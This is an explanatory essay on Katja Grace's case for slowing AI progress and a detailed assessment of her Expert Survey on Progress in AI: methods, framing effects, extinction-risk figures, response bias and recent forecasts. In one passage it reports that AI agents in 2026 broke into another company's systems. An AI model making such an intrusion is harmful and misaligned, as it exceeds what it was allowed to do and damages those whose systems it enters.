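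Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a pause could make AI more dangerous later. Chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve while developers waited, so the next system might be a much bigger jump. Grace raised a similar problem on Hear This Idea. If companies agreed not to build GPT-5 while hardware kept improving, progress might continue at the same pace but where everyone else couldn't see it. She accepted that this could be worse than no pause.

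This is a good reason to prefer limiting chips or funding to only delaying releases. It's a weaker argument against slowing down in general. Unless developers catch up completely after a pause, people still gain some time, which they have to weigh against the danger of a bigger jump.

Regulators might also choose the wrong rules because they don't understand AI. Grace replies that badly informed regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and that obstructing a field takes less understanding than helping it. But clumsy rules could also slow safety research, and then a delay would help much less.

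Moorhouse suggested that early warnings could use up people's trust, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Grace saw credibility as something you bet, and you end up with more of it if you turn out to be right. She expected AI to keep looking scary over the next few years. People also want to know why a system made a decision about their lives, and she thought such explanations were far out of reach. A successful early pause would also help by showing everyone that a pause was possible.

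### The pause letter and what came after

This thinking explains why Grace signed the pause letter. She expected that if the letter failed but attracted plenty of attention, it would help the next attempt. The people who wrote it had to worry that an ignored letter would make the idea look hopeless. But the letter already existed when Grace considered signing, so she only had to decide whether she wanted it to have more support. She also thought that people who want something far from the status quo should ask for roughly that, because small requests may never change what seems possible.

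Grace knew that a six-month pause might only let other companies catch up with the leader and make the race fiercer afterwards. If the only choice were between that and no pause, she thought no pause might be better. But she considered both outcomes bad, and she expected a short pause to make a substantial one more likely.

The leading companies didn't pause. Grace's bet on credibility still looks good, because in 2026 AI agents broke into another company's systems and politicians began proposing measures much stronger than the letter. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) describes one of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress hasn't passed it. Attention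 made bigger requests possible, as Grace expected, but it hasn't yet led to the pause she wanted.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This supports Grace's view that commercial pressure can be resisted. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and keeping a finished model from the public doesn't stop work on the next one. Shah's objection also applies most directly to this kind of delay.

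The companies' main agreement with the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't require them to slow down either. They signed it in September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could give each company a reason to trust that the others are being careful, which would make holding back less risky. For now, the accord falls far short of Grace's idea of stopping a category of work until it is safe.

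The US government has done more to slow its rival, China. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame notes that many national security officials still see AI as an arms race that the country must win. In November 2026, a new rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026).

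Grace's 2022 list of ways to slow AI included limiting computing power, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that this can work. But the United States is restricting a competitor while its own companies continue developing AI, so China has little reason to take the restriction as a sign that Americans fear the technology itself.

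## What do AI researchers expect, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

Grace has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, was the latest when Hear This Idea released its episode. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers that Grace's team knew of. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results of both surveys and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

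That same month Grace promised the 2024 results "soon", but AI Impacts still had not posted any on its blog in May 2026. The 2023 answers are therefore the newest available, and the respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the AI agents of 2026.

### How the survey works

In 2023 the team looked for everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had working email addresses for about 18,500 people, and 15 percent of them answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's feelings about extinction wouldn't affect whether they took part. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone.

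To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. They also worded some questions in several ways and gave each version to a different random group. If the groups answer very differently, the cause is probably a *framing effect*, meaning that the wording influenced the answers.

For questions about timing, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone might see a 10 percent chance of a milestone within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three points. It has two adjustable numbers, starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 percent. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the chance that person *i*'s curve gives to the milestone arriving within *t* years, the combined forecast for *n* people is the average:

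*F(t)* = [*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*] / *n*

The headline date is the year when the combined forecast, *F(t)*, reaches 50 percent, not the median researcher's guess. Respondents who expect very long delays push this date later. For example, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents answered "never", the rest would have to give an average probability of 62.5 percent before the combined forecast reached 50 percent.

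### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey defines machines that can do everything in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them.

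| Survey | Machine intelligence, 10% chance | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for machine intelligence barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Their forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in that same period.

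The 69-year gap between the two combined forecasts is puzzling. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it's hard to see what would be left of the job. The two earlier surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the question about full automation had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That could easily make the obstacles to automation more vivid. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

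A smaller change in wording also shifted the forecast considerably. The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of machine intelligence to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

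So the answers support the claim that many researchers think it could happen within a few decades, but not one as precise as "researchers expect this in 2047". The move towards earlier dates is also fairly solid, because the team used the same wordings in both years and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was for an earlier date than the combined 2022 forecast.

### Mostly hopeful, with a 5 percent chance of the worst

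Every respondent had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The mean, which was higher because a minority gave much larger numbers, fell from 14 to 9 percent.

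Nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

Each person also got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The share who put the chance at 10 percent or more was 47 percent when the cause was AI advances in general, 41 percent when it was AI advances within a hundred years, and 51 percent when it was people's inability to control advanced AI. On the five-way question, the share was 38 percent.

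Respondents gave a slightly higher probability to a catastrophe from losing control of AI than to one from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered each version of the question, so the difference could be chance, but respondents don't seem to have been adding up the possible routes to disaster. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to give the loss-of-control version a median of 10 percent, while the others had 5.

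None of these figures is strictly a risk of extinction. Grace's *FAQ* (2025), a long defense of the survey and its methods, lists this among the survey's weaknesses. The questions also cover outcomes in which people survive without power, and some respondents wrote that they had other dangers in mind. Saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction therefore overstates their answers.

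In 2023 the team also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower, including 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster. The question told people to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual worry about careless rivals getting ahead. Even so, only a minority favored the slowdown that Grace's essay asks people to consider, although 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

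Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Because this is a different survey, some of the increase could come from who answered and how the question was worded.

### Who answers, and who pays

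People who worry about AI may be more likely to take a survey like this. Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably do take part more often, but that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. The median risk was 5 percent among those who had given it little or very little thought, compared with 9 percent among those who had thought about it a lot. Few people quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it.

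This is good evidence that committed worriers aren't responsible for the 5 percent figure. It is weaker evidence about the views of the 85 percent of researchers who never replied. About 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If all the researchers who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, that 58 percent would amount to only about 9 percent of everyone the team contacted. There is no reason to believe the two groups differ that much, but a survey with this response rate can't rule out a smaller difference.

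The team used public information to compare samples of people who had and hadn't answered. Women and researchers in industry were noticeably less likely to respond, as were people whose work had been cited at least a thousand times. That last pattern fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation and told Scientific American that junior people were more likely to answer. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among highly cited respondents, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among all respondents.

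Some critics noticed that only a fraction of respondents had answered a given question about extinction and concluded that the others had skipped it. Grace replies that the survey assigned questions at random, and that at least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of the extinction question. The smallest of the three groups in 2023 had 655 people. In a random group of that size, a percentage will usually be within about four points of the result for all respondents. The 2022 groups had only around 150 people each, so their results are less precise.

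Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement increasingly concerned with AI as a threat to humanity. Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anybody. She also says it would be odd to pay respondents about $100,000 to reduce bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders.

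That addresses the concern that someone skewed the results, but it is a weaker answer to objections about the choice of subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, saying many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

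Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the five-way question but not to the three direct ones, which got similar or higher answers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because a respondent with no particular catastrophe in mind can still type "5" and is not asked to explain it. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, even if others focus on other topics.

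One of those others came from University College London. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, and they reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. The team argues that asking scientists for probabilities of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

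The 3 percent and the 5 percent are compatible, because someone can see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. Grace's own respondents had similar priorities. 86 percent of them said that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other danger on the list. The London survey does show that it would be wrong to describe AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction.

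The two teams have also argued about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for their survey, counting everyone who started it, while Grace puts it at 4 percent, counting only the answers they analyzed. If only completed surveys count, the rate is about 5 percent for O'Donovan's survey and 14 percent for Grace's.

### Does 5 percent mean 5 percent?

People who rarely think in probabilities might say 5 percent when they just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The best evidence for this comes from *Forecasting existential risks*, a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Some graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'.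 A drop that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

Grace doesn't think AI researchers are making this mistake. Someone who meant a tiny number but felt obliged to use whole percentages would presumably write 0 or 1. Many people gave 10 percent or far more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that the lower answers aren't clearly better. Seeing a list of lightning strikes and similar accidents might push people towards small numbers.

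She also argues that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have probably seen more examples of unlikely events, give somewhat higher estimates. This part of her argument is weak, because people who were already worried are more likely to think about the subject. Grace could easily test whether such examples change the estimates by showing the lightning examples to a random half of her next respondents. Until someone runs that test, some of the 5% answers may just mean "I can't rule it out".

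Karger's team questioned specialists and 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about an eighth of the median AI expert's 3 percent. The experts' figure is fairly close to the one from Grace's survey, especially as Karger's question was only about extinction and had a deadline.

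Superforecasters' record is a reason to listen to them, but people earn that title on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has a record of forecasting extinction. Their more recent forecasts suggest that they started out underrating AI, at least compared with the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, to place AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over those nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, which left the two groups nearly level. They were rating AI's importance, however, and a superforecaster can believe AI will matter as much as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone.

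### Newer dates, and the mathematics of 2026

The same panel gave newer dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the year by which the experts see a 50 percent chance of agreement would fall between 2050 and 2065.

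These dates are surprisingly late. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than Grace's, which includes tasks like wiring a house. Her respondents were surveyed two and a half years earlier, before a great deal of progress, and still gave 2047. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, which may account for some of the difference.

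The panel's short-range forecasts soon looked too low. Its members predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

One milestone in Grace's 2023 survey concerned mathematical questions that had stayed open for many years, like those that carry a Millennium Prize. Given a list of them, AI had to solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents expected this about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel, with even odds of it happening by around 2050. They even expected it later than machines that do every task better than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of the Forecasting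 Research Institute's experts gave an 81 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent.

In 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem about how the prime numbers are distributed.

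The survey's wording is "without more input", so it matters how much help the AI had. The nearest match is a batch of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On any reasonable reading, AI has reached the milestone or come very close, more than 20 years ahead of the even-odds date.

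Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 percent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months, and almost all answered before OpenAI posted its batch. When Grace's team asked AI researchers in 2023 to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical".

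One early arrival doesn't refute a forecast that gave the event even odds by 2050, because the forecast also allowed some chance of it happening sooner. But this was a large miss on a question close to the respondents' own field, and it makes 2047 look late for work that consists mainly of thinking. It is weaker evidence about everything else, because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from, but there is no such check on whether a patient was treated well or a house was wired well. Researchers haven't always been too cautious, either. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates.

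The risk figures are much harder to check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what AI can do, while the danger depends on what such systems aim for and how people respond. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which is a reason to put the risk above 5 percent. But someone who thinks the systems will do what people ask could accept the new dates and keep the old estimate. The researchers misjudged the mathematics so badly that they may well have misjudged the risk too, but the mistake could be in either direction. Whether the true risk is 5 percent or 0.38 percent, the most likely result is that nothing terrible happens, so the outcome probably won't show which figure was right.
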